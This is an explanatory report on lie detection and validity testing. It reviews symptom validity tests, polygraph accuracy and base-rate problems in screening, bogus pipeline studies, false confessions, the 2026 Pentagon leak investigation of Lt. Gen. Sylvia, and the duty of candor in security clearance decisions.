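Researchers are looking for measures that are harder to prepare for, much as polygraph examiners try to defeat countermeasures. One is response time, which *Response Time Measures as Supplementary Validity Indicators* examines. People can control which picture they choose more easily than how many milliseconds they take to choose it. Sweet and colleagues say timing adds sensitivity, and also recommend checking results across several tests for patterns that brain damage does not produce.

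### Genuine patients who fail

Some illnesses make the tests unusable at their normal cutoffs. Roor and colleagues singled out two groups: severely ill people with schizophrenia, and older people with mild cognitive impairment, most of whom had very little schooling. Of the 85 people in these groups, 70% failed. In *To adjust or not to adjust*, a study of older Portuguese adults with dementia, the TOMM cutoff had to be lowered to 32 correct answers for 94% of the patients to pass.

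Language seems to be less of a problem for the TOMM. Martin and colleagues found specificity above 90% in most samples of people whose first language was not English. But Sweet and colleagues note that fewer studies have examined ethnic minorities, so nobody knows the error rate for many groups. They tell examiners to adjust thresholds where culture or language affects scores, which is difficult without that research.

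The 20 participants in the AACN statement nevertheless agreed unanimously that every evaluation should address validity, whether or not a lawsuit is involved. Their unanimity is not surprising, because the organizers had invited people who study and teach validity testing. The participants' best argument is that clinicians who judge credibility by their own impressions do poorly, sometimes no better than chance. This fits the laboratory results on lie detection in the first section.

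### From an invalid score to a conclusion

A failed test does not show why the person failed. *Causal attribution in forensic psychological injury* (2026) lists misunderstanding, fatigue, pain and psychiatric disorganization alongside feigning as reasons for poor data. *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests* (2026) links overreporting among hospital patients to alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. People with factitious disorder deceive on purpose, but they want to be patients and may have nothing else to gain. An examiner needs evidence of both intent and an outside reward to call someone a malingerer. A failed test is strong evidence of intent only if the score is significantly below chance.

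Even a proven malingerer may be ill. Someone with a real concussion may exaggerate his headaches because he fears the insurer won't believe him. An invalid test result means the examiner can't rely on his answers, but it doesn't show that he is healthy. The examiner has to judge the claim from other evidence, such as brain scans, work history and how the claimant behaves when he doesn't know he is being watched.

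His medical file may be less useful than it looks. Sweet and colleagues warn that doctors often write down what patients tell them without checking it, so a thick file may repeat the same self-report many times.

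## How the polygraph works and how often it errs

A polygraph examiner looks for signs of distortion in a person's body, rather than in their answers as with validity tests. While the person answers yes-or-no questions, the instrument records their breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. The examiner has to infer a lie from the pattern of reactions, because the instrument does not measure lying itself.

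The main scientific assessment of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A committee of the US National Academies wrote it under contract with the Department of Energy, which had begun screening staff with the polygraph in 1999 after a spying scandal at its nuclear weapons laboratories. At that time most American police departments also gave polygraph tests to job applicants.

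### The comparison question test

Some people react strongly to everything, so a jump in heart rate means little by itself. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions. In the oldest format, they compare reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with reactions to neutral ones such as "Is today Friday?" The comparison question test, the format most widely used in the United States, instead compares them with reactions to questions that should trouble honest people too.

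According to the National Research Council, a polygraph examination begins with an interview of 30 minutes to two hours or more. The examiner goes over the questions and tries to convince the person that the machine works, using demonstrations that are sometimes deceptive. In one common demonstration, the person picks a playing card and denies having picked it, and the examiner then shows that the instrument detected the lie.

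The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks two main kinds of question. A relevant question is about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" A comparison question is about a vaguer misdeed, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the probable-lie version, the examiner leads the person to answer "no", assuming that nearly everyone has stolen something and will feel uneasy about denying it. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the person to lie by answering "no". In both versions, a guilty person should react more to the relevant question and an innocent person more to the comparison question.

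Many examiners score the charts on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. For each relevant question, they score each bodily measure separately, giving −3 if the reaction to the relevant question is much stronger than the reaction to the comparison question, 0 if the two are equal, and +3 if the reaction to the comparison question is much stronger. For example, scores of −1 for breathing, −2 for skin conductance and 0 for blood pressure give a total of −3 for that question. The examiner repeats the questions, adds up the scores and compares the sum with fixed cutoffs. A clearly negative sum counts as a sign of deception, a clearly positive sum counts as a sign of truthfulness, and anything in between is inconclusive.

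There are several theories of why a liar should react more to the relevant question. According to one, the urge to tell the truth conflicts with the urge to deny it. According to others, people learn to associate lying with distress, or fear punishment if the lie fails. But no bodily reaction occurs only when people lie, and the National Research Council points out that these theories also predict strong reactions from some honest people. Someone who expects a false accusation, or has suffered one before, may fear the relevant question even when answering it truthfully. An honest weapons scientist may react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft because espionage is more alarming.

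Probable-lie tests rely on people denying common faults when they answer the comparison questions, though some personality questionnaires treat the same kind of denial as a warning sign. An honest person who has never stolen anything, or who feels no guilt about a stolen pencil, may hardly react to a comparison question about theft and so get a score that looks deceptive.

### The concealed information test

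The psychologist David Lykken devised a different test in 1959 to reduce the danger to innocent people. It looks for recognition instead of lying. Suppose a burglar got in through a bathroom window and the police have kept that secret. The examiner asks whether the burglar used the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor, and the suspect says "no" to each. A suspect who was not there has no reason to react more to the window than to the other options.

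An innocent person will still react most strongly to the right answer by chance one time in five. With five such questions, the probability of doing so every time is:

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125, or about 0.03%

So the examiner can limit the risk to innocent people by asking enough questions. The calculation is valid only if the crime's details have not leaked and the right answer does not stand out to someone who knows nothing about the crime.

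This test has better theoretical support because psychologists understand the reaction it uses. People show an "orienting response", including increased skin conductance, when something new or personally significant catches their attention, such as their own name in a noisy room. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, in *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, note that people react to details they recognize even when they have no incentive to hide them and do not answer aloud. The test therefore does not depend on liars being more frightened than honest people. In two surveys they cite, 77% of responding psychophysiologists and 72% of responding members of the American Psychological Association considered the test's principles scientifically sound.

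The concealed information test can still go wrong. A burglar may not have noticed the detail that the police chose, and an innocent person may react to a detail because it resembles something in his own life. If the murder weapon was a revolver, an innocent suspect who illegally owns a different handgun may react to every question about handguns.

The test is also useless for general screening. A detective writing the burglary question knows about the window, but a security agency does not know whether any of its employees has spied, let alone which details a spy would recognize, so it has no right answer to put among the wrong ones. Even in criminal cases, only Japan had used the test extensively when Ben-Shakhar and Elaad wrote, and they knew of only two published field studies.

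### Accuracy in the studies

The National Research Council measured accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will get a more deceptive-looking score than a randomly chosen truthful person. It differs from the percentage of correct verdicts, which also depends on the cutoff and on what share of the people tested are lying.

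The National Research Council committee found 57 studies good enough to use, though it considered the general quality of the evidence low. It took 52 sets of laboratory results from them, covering 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers who lied or told the truth about a staged crime. The median accuracy index was 0.86. Seven sets of results from real investigations had a median of 0.89, but they covered only 582 tests. At cutoffs that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the tests caught between 43% and 100% of liars, depending on the study.

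The concealed information test did slightly better than the comparison question test, with a median index of 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference could have been chance. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad pooled 80 laboratory studies of the concealed information test that used skin conductance, and found an average effect size of 1.55. This means that people who knew the hidden details scored on average 1.55 standard deviations above people who did not. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, one can convert this figure, d, to the council's index:

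index = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. An effect size of 1.55 gives an index of 0.86, and the 2.09 found for mock crimes gives 0.93. So the concealed information test may well be more accurate, but the evidence for that is weaker than the case for the theory behind the test.

The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents could separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It limited this finding to people without training in beating the test, and thought the studies overstated accuracy in ordinary use. Laboratory volunteers lie about one clear, recent act and face no serious consequences. In real investigations, examiners often know the evidence against a suspect before they start, which can influence how they run the test and read the chart. Medical tests, too, usually perform worse in general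 practice than in their initial trials.

There was far less evidence on screening, where the questions are vaguer. An employee who once told a spouse something about work may not know how to truthfully answer "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A Defense Department study of mock screening reported that the test caught about 85% of liars and cleared about 78% of truthful people. But examiners questioned the truthful people who failed and removed some from the study after finding another explanation for their reactions, which made the false alarm rate look lower than it was.

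The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its index was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results the committee had collected, and the study did not meet the committee's minimum standards. In several mock-screening studies, examiners could not reliably tell which question a liar had lied about. An examiner who follows up on the question that drew the strongest reaction may therefore get an admission about something minor and miss the serious matter.

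### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Something very rare is hard to find even with an accurate test. The National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected of real polygraph testing. The results depend on where the agency sets the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
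| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Suspicious", to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| "Friendly", to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious cutoff, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find 8 of the 10 spies. Failing the test raises the probability that a person is a spy from 0.1% to only 0.5%. With the friendly cutoff, failing raises it to 4.9%, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their jobs and have a passed test on file, as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did while he was spying for Moscow.

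Passing the test with the friendly cutoff is almost no evidence of loyalty, since it lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The test classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would be right about 99.9% of them.

Every cutoff involves this tradeoff. Lowering it to catch more spies always flags more loyal employees too, and only a more accurate test can reduce both errors. The test would have to be far more accurate for half of the people who fail it to be spies. If it still caught 8 spies, only 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees could fail, a false alarm rate of 0.08%, compared with 16% at the suspicious cutoff.

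The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 83% of those who fail at the suspicious cutoff are guilty. Good results with suspects are therefore weak evidence that the polygraph works in screening, and the National Research Council warned against treating them as a reason to screen employees.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead to an investigation and never by itself to a decision about someone's job. The committee thought screening might still deter some people and prompt admissions, but these effects depend on people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy.

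The Department of Energy largely took this advice. In 2006 it stopped screening people without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, though the new rules still allowed tests as part of random counterintelligence checks. The number of employees subject to testing fell from an estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

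### The defenders' case

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body of examiners in the United States, defends the evidence for the polygraph. According to the Congressional Research Service, the association cited 80 research projects since 1980 that found accuracies of 80% to 98%. The association conceded that most of them concerned specific incidents and that there was little research on screening, which it blamed on a lack of funding. But it argued that examiners record the same bodily reactions in both settings and that the same psychology may apply, so it saw no reason to expect screening to be much less accurate.

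*Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, a later review for the association's board by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, pooled 45 samples with 3,723 examinations. Defenders now put average accuracy at 89% for tests about one incident and 85% for screening tests that cover several issues. A meta-analysis of 138 sets of results by Honts and his co-authors found that the comparison question test worked better when people were more motivated. Defenders can cite this finding against the complaint that volunteers have too little at stake, since it suggests that laboratory studies might understate accuracy. One author of the meta-analysis worked for Converus, a company that sells a rival lie-detection system.

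William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They found that its quality had changed little since the National Research Council's 2003 review, and that the review's conclusions still stood. They argued that the comparison question test does better than chance but its error rate is unknown, and that its defenders had misrepresented the 2003 review by citing it to support accuracy claims of 90% or more.

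One reason nobody knows the error rate is that researchers often use confessions to establish who was guilty. Iacono illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in 1991. In a simplified version, 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph that works no better than a coin toss, so 50 fail and 50 pass. The examiner presses only those who fail, and 20 of them confess. A researcher who later studies only the cases with confessions will find 20 guilty people who all failed, and conclude that the test catches every liar. The 50 who passed are missing from the study because nobody pressed them to confess.

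*Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), a reply in the polygraph association's journal, criticizes how Iacono constructed his example. But the bias does not depend on his particular numbers, and the National Research Council had raised the same concern about field studies.

Much of this dispute matters little for screening. If the defenders' 85% accuracy figure is right and applies equally to liars and truthful people, testing the same 10,000 employees would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 spies and flag about 1,500 loyal people, which is nearly the same result as in the critics' table.

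A stronger defense is that agencies can combine the polygraph with other methods, just as doctors often screen patients with an imperfect test and then give a better one to those who test positive. The National Research Council agreed that combining methods should help in theory, but it found no serious research on doing so in security screening and no more accurate test to use as the follow-up.

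If the 1,606 people who failed at the suspicious cutoff took a different test that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 6 spies and 256 loyal people would fail both. After a third such test, about 5 spies and 41 loyal people would remain. That group would be small enough to investigate properly, but about half of the spies would have passed at least one test. More loyal people would remain if the same nervous employees failed every time. A background investigation would be a better second step than another test of bodily reactions, because its mistakes have different causes.

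### Countermeasures

People can deliberately change every reaction a polygraph records, by mental or physical means. The National Research Council found that some of these methods apparently let liars pass in the laboratory. It could not establish whether they would also fool an examiner trained to look for them, and it had no access to classified research on the subject.

The danger is greatest with the people screening is meant to find. A foreign intelligence service can train its agents, while a loyal employee has little reason to prepare and may look suspicious for trying. If training halved the share of spies caught at the suspicious cutoff, the agency would catch 4 instead of 8 and still flag 1,598 loyal people. Coached claimants cause a similar problem for tests of feigned memory loss, though spies have more to lose and get better training.

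### Eye movements and artificial intelligence

The Pentagon has been looking for a better instrument than the polygraph. One candidate is EyeDetect, a commercial system from Converus that uses a camera to track a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. Software turns the measurements into a credibility score. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traced the project through budget documents. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing the system on staff in specialized training, with mixed results. Government researchers then commissioned their own scoring algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and later planned field trials in Texas.

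The budget for fiscal 2026 still described plans to collect eye-movement data but listed no new money for them. According to Biometric Update, the directives on security clearances do not authorize officials to use such data as evidence in deciding cases. Measuring the eyes instead of sweat does not remove the older problems, since an honest person may find a question alarming for many reasons. Any test with an index of 0.90 would produce the numbers in the table above, whatever it measured.

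Eye tracking is only part of the Pentagon's effort. Defense News reported in October 2026 that current budget documents put the cost of a program called Polygraph+ at $31 million. The program includes scoring algorithms, decision aids for examiners and thermal cameras meant to detect stress from changes in blood flow. Slides from 2021 to 2025 also described AI models that would assess emotions or detect "deceptive speech". In July 2026 a Pentagon official was still explaining the advantages of such analysis.

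On September 30 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for clearances, gave Defense News a different account. It said active research for the project, which it now called "Modernizing Polygraph", included no generative AI, large language models, facial coding, micro-expression analysis or voice analysis. It did not mention the other models for detecting deception in language, and later declined to describe the project's scope. The published statement does not rule out algorithms that score ordinary polygraph charts. The 2003 committee thought computer scoring might improve accuracy by using more of the recorded data, but found that it had not yet done so.

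Leaving out the face and the voice makes sense. AI analysis of speech, voices or faces has about a 50% chance of identifying a lie, according to Defense News, which is no better than the human judges did in Bond and DePaulo's studies. The Pentagon official said in July that developers had trained the models mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies, so even good results would not show how well the models work on people whose careers depend on the outcome.

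## Admissions people make when they believe lies can be detected

A polygraph that can't tell liars from honest people might still be useful for getting admissions, because it only has to convince people that it will expose their lies. Psychologists have built a box with no working sensors that could do this.

### A machine that only seems to read minds

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, set out a way of getting franker answers about sensitive attitudes. They assumed that nobody wants a machine to second-guess them. One version used a fake electromyograph, an instrument that measures electrical activity in muscles, and went as follows:

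1. The participant answers a few harmless questions about films and music on paper. An accomplice of the experimenter secretly copies the answers.
2. The participant sits at a console with a steering wheel that moves a pointer along a scale from −3 to +3. The experimenter attaches electrodes to her forearms and tells her that the machine detects which way her muscles start to turn the wheel, before she can censor the reaction.
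3. The experimenter locks the wheel and reads out the same questions. Lights flash, and a needle swings to the answer she gave on paper, because the accomplice is moving it from the next room.
4. The experimenter invites her to try to fool the machine on one question, and she fails.
5. They compare the readings with her questionnaire and find that all of them match.
6. The experimenter hides the meter, asks about the sensitive subject and has her predict each reading.

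Harold Sigall and his colleague Page used this machine with 60 white American men. Half of the men judged how well various traits described Americans, and the other half did the same for Black people. Within each half, some predicted the machine's readings and the rest filled in an ordinary rating form. Positive numbers in the table mean the men thought the trait was characteristic of the group.

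| Trait | Group judged | Ordinary form | Predicting the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Americans | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| Honest | Black people | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Lazy | Americans | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Lazy | Black people | −0.73 | 0.60 |

Jones and Sigall thought the men might have hidden their prejudice on paper and admitted it when hooked up to the machine, but they warned against assuming this. Men who were unsure of their own views may have overstated their prejudice to the experimenter, since being shown to be more tolerant than they had claimed would be less embarrassing than being shown to be more bigoted. Or the machine may have prompted them to report their gut feelings and the form their considered opinions, in which case both answers were honest. Jones and Sigall also pointed out that nobody had tried simply taking participants aside and asking them to be completely candid,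 which might have worked just as well.

### Whether the extra admissions are true

These explanations are hard to tell apart when the questions are about attitudes, because there is no independent fact to check the answers against. In 1978 Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi created such a fact. An accomplice gave students information about a test before they took it, and the experimenter later asked whether they had known anything in advance. Students who thought they were attached to a lie detector were more likely to admit that they had. The researchers knew these admissions were true because they had planted the information. But an experiment like this can't measure false admissions unless it also questions people who received no information.

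Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, pooled 31 studies and found that the bogus pipeline reliably shifted answers in the direction expected if people were trying less hard to look good. The shift was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output, as in the original procedure, than when they only answered questions.

The effect can also be very small. In *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley pooled 30 comparisons, with 6,437 participants, from studies that asked people whether they smoked. Researchers collected saliva or breath samples and told people that these would reveal smoking, though only some laboratories analyzed them. The average effect, weighted by sample size, was only 0.05 standard deviations. If 20% of people admitted smoking on an ordinary questionnaire, an effect of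 that size would raise the figure to about 22%.

The average conceals a large difference between ways of presenting the test:

| How researchers presented the test | Average effect | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live demonstration | 1.16 | 1 |
| Live demonstration and video | 0.92 | 1 |
| Video | 0.22 | 5 |
| Spoken explanation | 0.01 | 19 |
| Cartoon | −0.03 | 4 |

The two largest effects come from a single study that gave the demonstrations to groups of only 15 and 21 people, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. The video result is better evidence that people need to see the test work. Merely telling people about it, as most of the comparisons did, had almost no effect.

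The procedure also works only when people have something to hide. The effect was 0.31 in the comparisons where researchers used the chemical test to leave out nonsmokers, and 0.02 in the others, where many participants had nothing to admit. The procedure had no advantage over randomized response in the one study that compared them. Randomized response uses a coin toss to hide what any individual's "yes" means, which removes much of the reason to lie and leaves fewer false answers for the threat of a test to change.

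A genuine test can have a similar effect. In the drug studies, people answered more accurately when they knew that a test would follow. Those researchers didn't need to hide how the test worked, because a urine test is still a real test when people understand it.

### Admissions as the polygraph's practical use

In 2003, a National Research Council committee treated admissions as a benefit of polygraph testing that is separate from accuracy and depends on people believing in the test. The committee based this on field reports and indirect scientific evidence. It also thought screening might discourage unsuitable applicants and increase public confidence in security agencies.

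People who work with the polygraph often defend it as a way to get admissions. McCuin (2017), a retired Army public affairs officer, supported polygraph tests for White House national security staff after a series of leaks. He cited a friend in the intelligence community who told him that the machine is often little more than a prop and that the threat of using it gets people to admit things. OODA Loop's *The Voodoo Box* quotes a Washington Post report in which many experts explained the polygraph's usefulness the same way.

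Field reports of this kind count the admissions that examiners obtain, but not how many a skilled interviewer would have obtained without the machine. Theresa Gannon and colleagues (2014) used a comparison group in a British study of sex offenders whom probation officers were supervising after prison. The officers reported more disclosures relevant to risk from offenders in areas with compulsory polygraph tests than from similar offenders under ordinary supervision elsewhere.

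This is better evidence than a count of admissions, but the researchers did not randomly assign offenders to the two groups, and the officers who reported the disclosures knew which offenders faced tests. The tested offenders also had extra interviews with an examiner, which gave them more chances to disclose. Comparing them with offenders who had equally long interviews without the machine would show how much the polygraph itself contributes.

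Probation is also a favorable setting for the polygraph because many supervised offenders have something relevant to report, such as forbidden contact with a child, and the probation officer can often check and act on what they report. An agency screening thousands of loyal employees to find a few spies has much less to gain from each interview.

The argument for keeping an inaccurate polygraph depends on several claims, each of which can be false: people believe in the polygraph, this belief leads some of them to admit true and important things they would otherwise hide, and the value of these admissions outweighs the harm to honest people.

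### Whether belief survives publicity

Jones and Sigall retell an old story about a prince who told a group of suspects that a donkey would bray when the guilty man pulled its tail. The prince had covered the tail with black powder, and he sent each suspect blindfolded into the next room to pull it. The guilty man didn't dare to touch the tail, so he came out with clean hands, which gave him away. The trick works only on suspects who don't know about the powder.

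The polygraph's weaknesses are public knowledge. During the Pentagon's search for leakers, Defense One published *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (O'Neill, 2026), an article by a former CIA officer with a headline that called the tests "more theater than fact". Agencies have kept using polygraphs despite decades of such criticism. POGO's *Intelligence chief uses unreliable lie detector technology to plug media leaks* describes how James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, expanded testing after leaks about operations against al-Qaeda. The continued use of polygraphs suggests that examiners still get admissions, but we can infer little from this about the people who don't make any.

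Publicity probably doesn't affect everyone equally. A trained spy has good reason to read the research, while a worried job applicant may know only what he has seen in films. The polygraph would then still prompt admissions from people with little to hide, but not from the people the agency most wants to find.

Some people may make admissions because they fear what will happen if they fail, even if they don't believe the polygraph works. An article in Defense One (2025) dismisses the polygraph as pseudoscience but still advises people who face a test, "Don't lie." Innocent people also fear failing, so the same fear could lead them to make admissions too.

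### False confessions

Innocent people sometimes confess to serious crimes and spend years in prison before a court clears them. A failed polygraph test can contribute to these false confessions. In 1973, Connecticut police questioned 18-year-old Peter Reilly about his mother's murder. After they told him he had failed a polygraph test, he began to doubt his memory and confessed. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, but the state later dropped the case.

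In a 1996 experiment, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had done. Students were more likely to sign a confession if a supposed witness said she had seen them press it, and some came to believe that they had. A failed polygraph test may have the same effect as the false witness. The more an innocent person trusts the machine, the stronger the evidence against him seems, and the more reason he has to give in or doubt his memory. Bluffing about the machine's accuracy can therefore produce false confessions as well as true ones.

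In the first section's example of 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom hide a disqualifying fact, 68% of the admissions were real. Suppose a polygraph test raises the share of those 50 who admit the fact from 40% to 80%, but also raises the share of the others who wrongly seem to admit it from 1% to 5%. The agency then gets 40 real admissions and about 48 false ones, so only 46% are real. An admission would be as strong evidence as before only if the second share rose to no more than 2%. Neither share is known for real polygraph screening.

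Examiners can't reliably recognize a false confession by listening to it. In research on confessions by juveniles, examiners' judgments did not significantly distinguish true confessions from false ones overall. Examiners trained in the Reid technique, a widely taught American method of interrogation, found the false confessions more believable than the true ones. Checking details that the person could know only by having done the act is safer. A recording of the whole interview can show whether the interrogator supplied those details first.

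### Admissions that don't matter

A true admission can still be useless, as when someone explains a strong reaction on the test by mentioning a document he once left on his desk. The National Research Council noted that people might count such an admission as either a success or a failure of the test. It also found no clear and stable agreement in any agency on how to judge answers to screening questions.

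If an agency counts every admission as a success, its program will look good even if no spy ever confesses. Conscientious employees probably make a disproportionate number of these admissions, because they worry about small breaches that others would forget. To judge the program fairly, the agency would have to count only admissions that would have changed a decision and that it could not have obtained by less expensive means.

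### What honest people pay

In the previous section's imaginary example, the cutoff that caught 8 of 10 spies also failed 1,598 loyal employees. Some of them would face months of suspicion and repeated interviews. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose skilled people this way, including some who would leave or never apply for fear of a false result. It also warned that confidence in the polygraph could lead officials to relax other precautions.

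An agency can avoid most false alarms by setting the cutoff so that almost nobody fails. The committee thought such a program might still deter people and produce admissions. This is probably the best version of the argument, since the agency gets some benefit from people's belief in the test and harms few of them. But the program is hard to run, because employees may stop believing in the test if they notice that almost everyone passes, and managers must not treat a pass as evidence of loyalty.

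### The Pentagon's search for leakers

In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a task force with the Justice Department to find and prosecute people who leaked to journalists. The following month, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which draws up strategy and war plans. According to Swan, Entous and Haberman in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, the investigators asked staff members whether they had given the press classified information, including about the munitions shortage caused by the war with Iran. Outlook India's *Trump Furious Over Munitions Leaks* relays CBS reporting that several dozen people elsewhere in the military had taken tests earlier in the summer and that, according to CBS's sources, every participant passed the questions about press leaks.

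That result would be very unlikely at a strict cutoff. In the example with 10 spies, an honest person has a 16% chance of failing at the strict cutoff, so the chance that 50 honest people would all pass is about 1 in 6,000. At the lenient cutoff that chance is about 82%, but a leaker would also pass 80% of the time. If the sources were right, the examiners were probably either lenient or willing to accept explanations and test again. In either case, 50 passes are weak evidence that none of the 50 was a leaker.

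On October 28 Hegseth dismissed Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy, plans and policy. The Pentagon at first gave no reason. An anonymous official then alleged that Sylvia had given journalists classified information about the wars in Iran and Ukraine and had failed three polygraph tests, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon accuses newly fired general of leaking sensitive information to the media* (2026). The official provided no evidence, and CBS News could not verify the allegations, according to its report *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*. The Pentagon's chief spokesman later cited an extensive Air Force investigation but did not name Sylvia or repeat the details.

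The American news outlet Axios then reported that Sylvia had confessed, according to a summary in the Hindustan Times. Axios had an internal investigation report in which Sylvia admitted sharing classified information with two journalists over about a year. A US official told Axios that Sylvia made the admission on video after failing four tests, one more than the Pentagon official had claimed. The report described a meeting at a diner in Virginia where Sylvia allegedly used notes from a secret document. According to the report, he cooperated and handed over his phone. He told investigators that he had accidentally deleted a conversation with one of the journalists, but officials suspected the deletion was deliberate.

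Other accounts contradict parts of this. CBS cites a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Sylvia had spoken to at least one journalist but denied sharing anything sensitive or classified. Two Pentagon sources told CBS that the dismissal was related to the polygraph tests but disputed that Sylvia had leaked classified information. *War Secretary Pete Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Strategist*, a Fox News story reposted by tuzarapost (2026), reports that The Atlantic's sources instead attributed the dismissal to Hegseth losing confidence in Sylvia amid tensions with the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby.

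By October 30 Sylvia had not responded to reporters' requests for comment, and CBS had not seen the internal report. It was also unclear whether he was one of the 50 people tested in August. If he was, either he failed later tests or one of the accounts is wrong.

The failed tests alone would be poor evidence against him. At the strict cutoff, a liar is five times as likely to fail as an honest person (80% against 16%). If one of 50 people with access to a secret had leaked it, a failed test would raise the probability that the person who failed it was the leaker from 2% to about 9%. Three failures would raise it to about 72% if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. An honest man who is afraid of losing his career may react the same way every time, and then the second and third failures add almost no evidence.

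The reported admission would be much stronger evidence, if the video exists and shows what Axios's source said it does. Investigators could compare Sylvia's account with his phone, his notes and the published articles. They would also need to establish what he admitted, because talking to a reporter without permission is different from giving the reporter secrets, and the Times and Axios disagree about this. Even a true confession would not prove that the polygraph produced it, since Sylvia was also answering questions and had given investigators his phone.

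Some of the harm does not depend on whether he is guilty. Two lawyers told CBS that the Pentagon broke the Privacy Act, which restricts what agencies may release from personal records, by publicizing the test results. Frank Rosenblatt, president of the National Institute of Military Justice, disagreed about the law but objected that "unreliable junk information" was being used in place of evidence.

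Hegseth had made similar accusations in 2025, when he dismissed three aides during another leak investigation and suggested on television that the evidence would go badly for them. Prosecutors charged none of them, and one later returned to work for the administration. That investigation also involved polygraph tests. Lamothe and Nakashima report in *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House* that the tests ended after an adviser who feared he would have to take one complained to the White House. A military aide whose result was inconclusive became a senior adviser to Hegseth.

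The Pentagon has referred Sylvia's case to the Justice Department. Courts do not admit polygraph results as evidence, so a prosecution would have to rely on the reported admission and whatever investigators found to support it.

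## The duty of candor in security clearance decisions

A polygraph examiner gets admissions by convincing people that a machine will expose their lies. The American security clearance system also threatens to punish a false answer more severely than many of the things an applicant might want to hide. If the threat works, most applicants with something to hide admit it, so a "no" is better evidence that the applicant is telling the truth.

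### From the questionnaire to the decision

Anyone who needs access to classified information first fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. For decades this was Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which the U.S. government is now replacing with the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. According to *Part A* of the new form, which every applicant completes, investigators may check the answers against records and earlier forms, and contact the applicant's employer and other people who know him. In some investigations they also interview the applicant, who can then correct or explain his answers. The checks may continue after he gets his clearance, under a system called continuous vetting.

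The record depends partly on what the applicant reports. Investigators search for records under the former names he lists, so if he leaves one out, they may also miss an arrest recorded under it.

An adjudicator then decides whether the applicant may hold a clearance, following the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, debt, alcohol and drugs. Under its "whole-person concept", adjudicators weigh all the reliable information about someone, favorable and unfavorable. For any troubling conduct they consider nine factors, including how serious and recent it was, how old the person was, why he did it and whether he is likely to do it again. They don't add up a score, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

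The directive gives self-reports no fixed weight, but several of its rules depend on them. An applicant who has used drugs can help his case by acknowledging it, showing that he has stopped, and signing a promise to abstain under which any further use is grounds for losing the clearance. Agencies may not act against someone solely because an examiner judged his polygraph charts deceptive, so what he admits during the test can matter more than the charts.

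### What Guideline E punishes

Guideline E, "Personal Conduct", covers lying during the process, including deliberately omitting, concealing or falsifying relevant facts on a security form, and deliberately misleading an investigator, an employer or a doctor involved in the decision. Refusing to answer questions fully and truthfully, or to take a required polygraph test, normally leads to a denial, so someone with something to hide generally has to admit it, lie or give up the clearance.

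The directive gives two reasons for treating concealment seriously. One is that lying to investigators "may be predictive" of whether a person will protect national security, which is a testable claim about behavior. The other is that concealment makes blackmail possible, because a foreign intelligence service can threaten to tell an agency about an employee's past only if the agency doesn't already know. The second reason holds even if people who lie on forms are no more likely than others to mishandle secrets.

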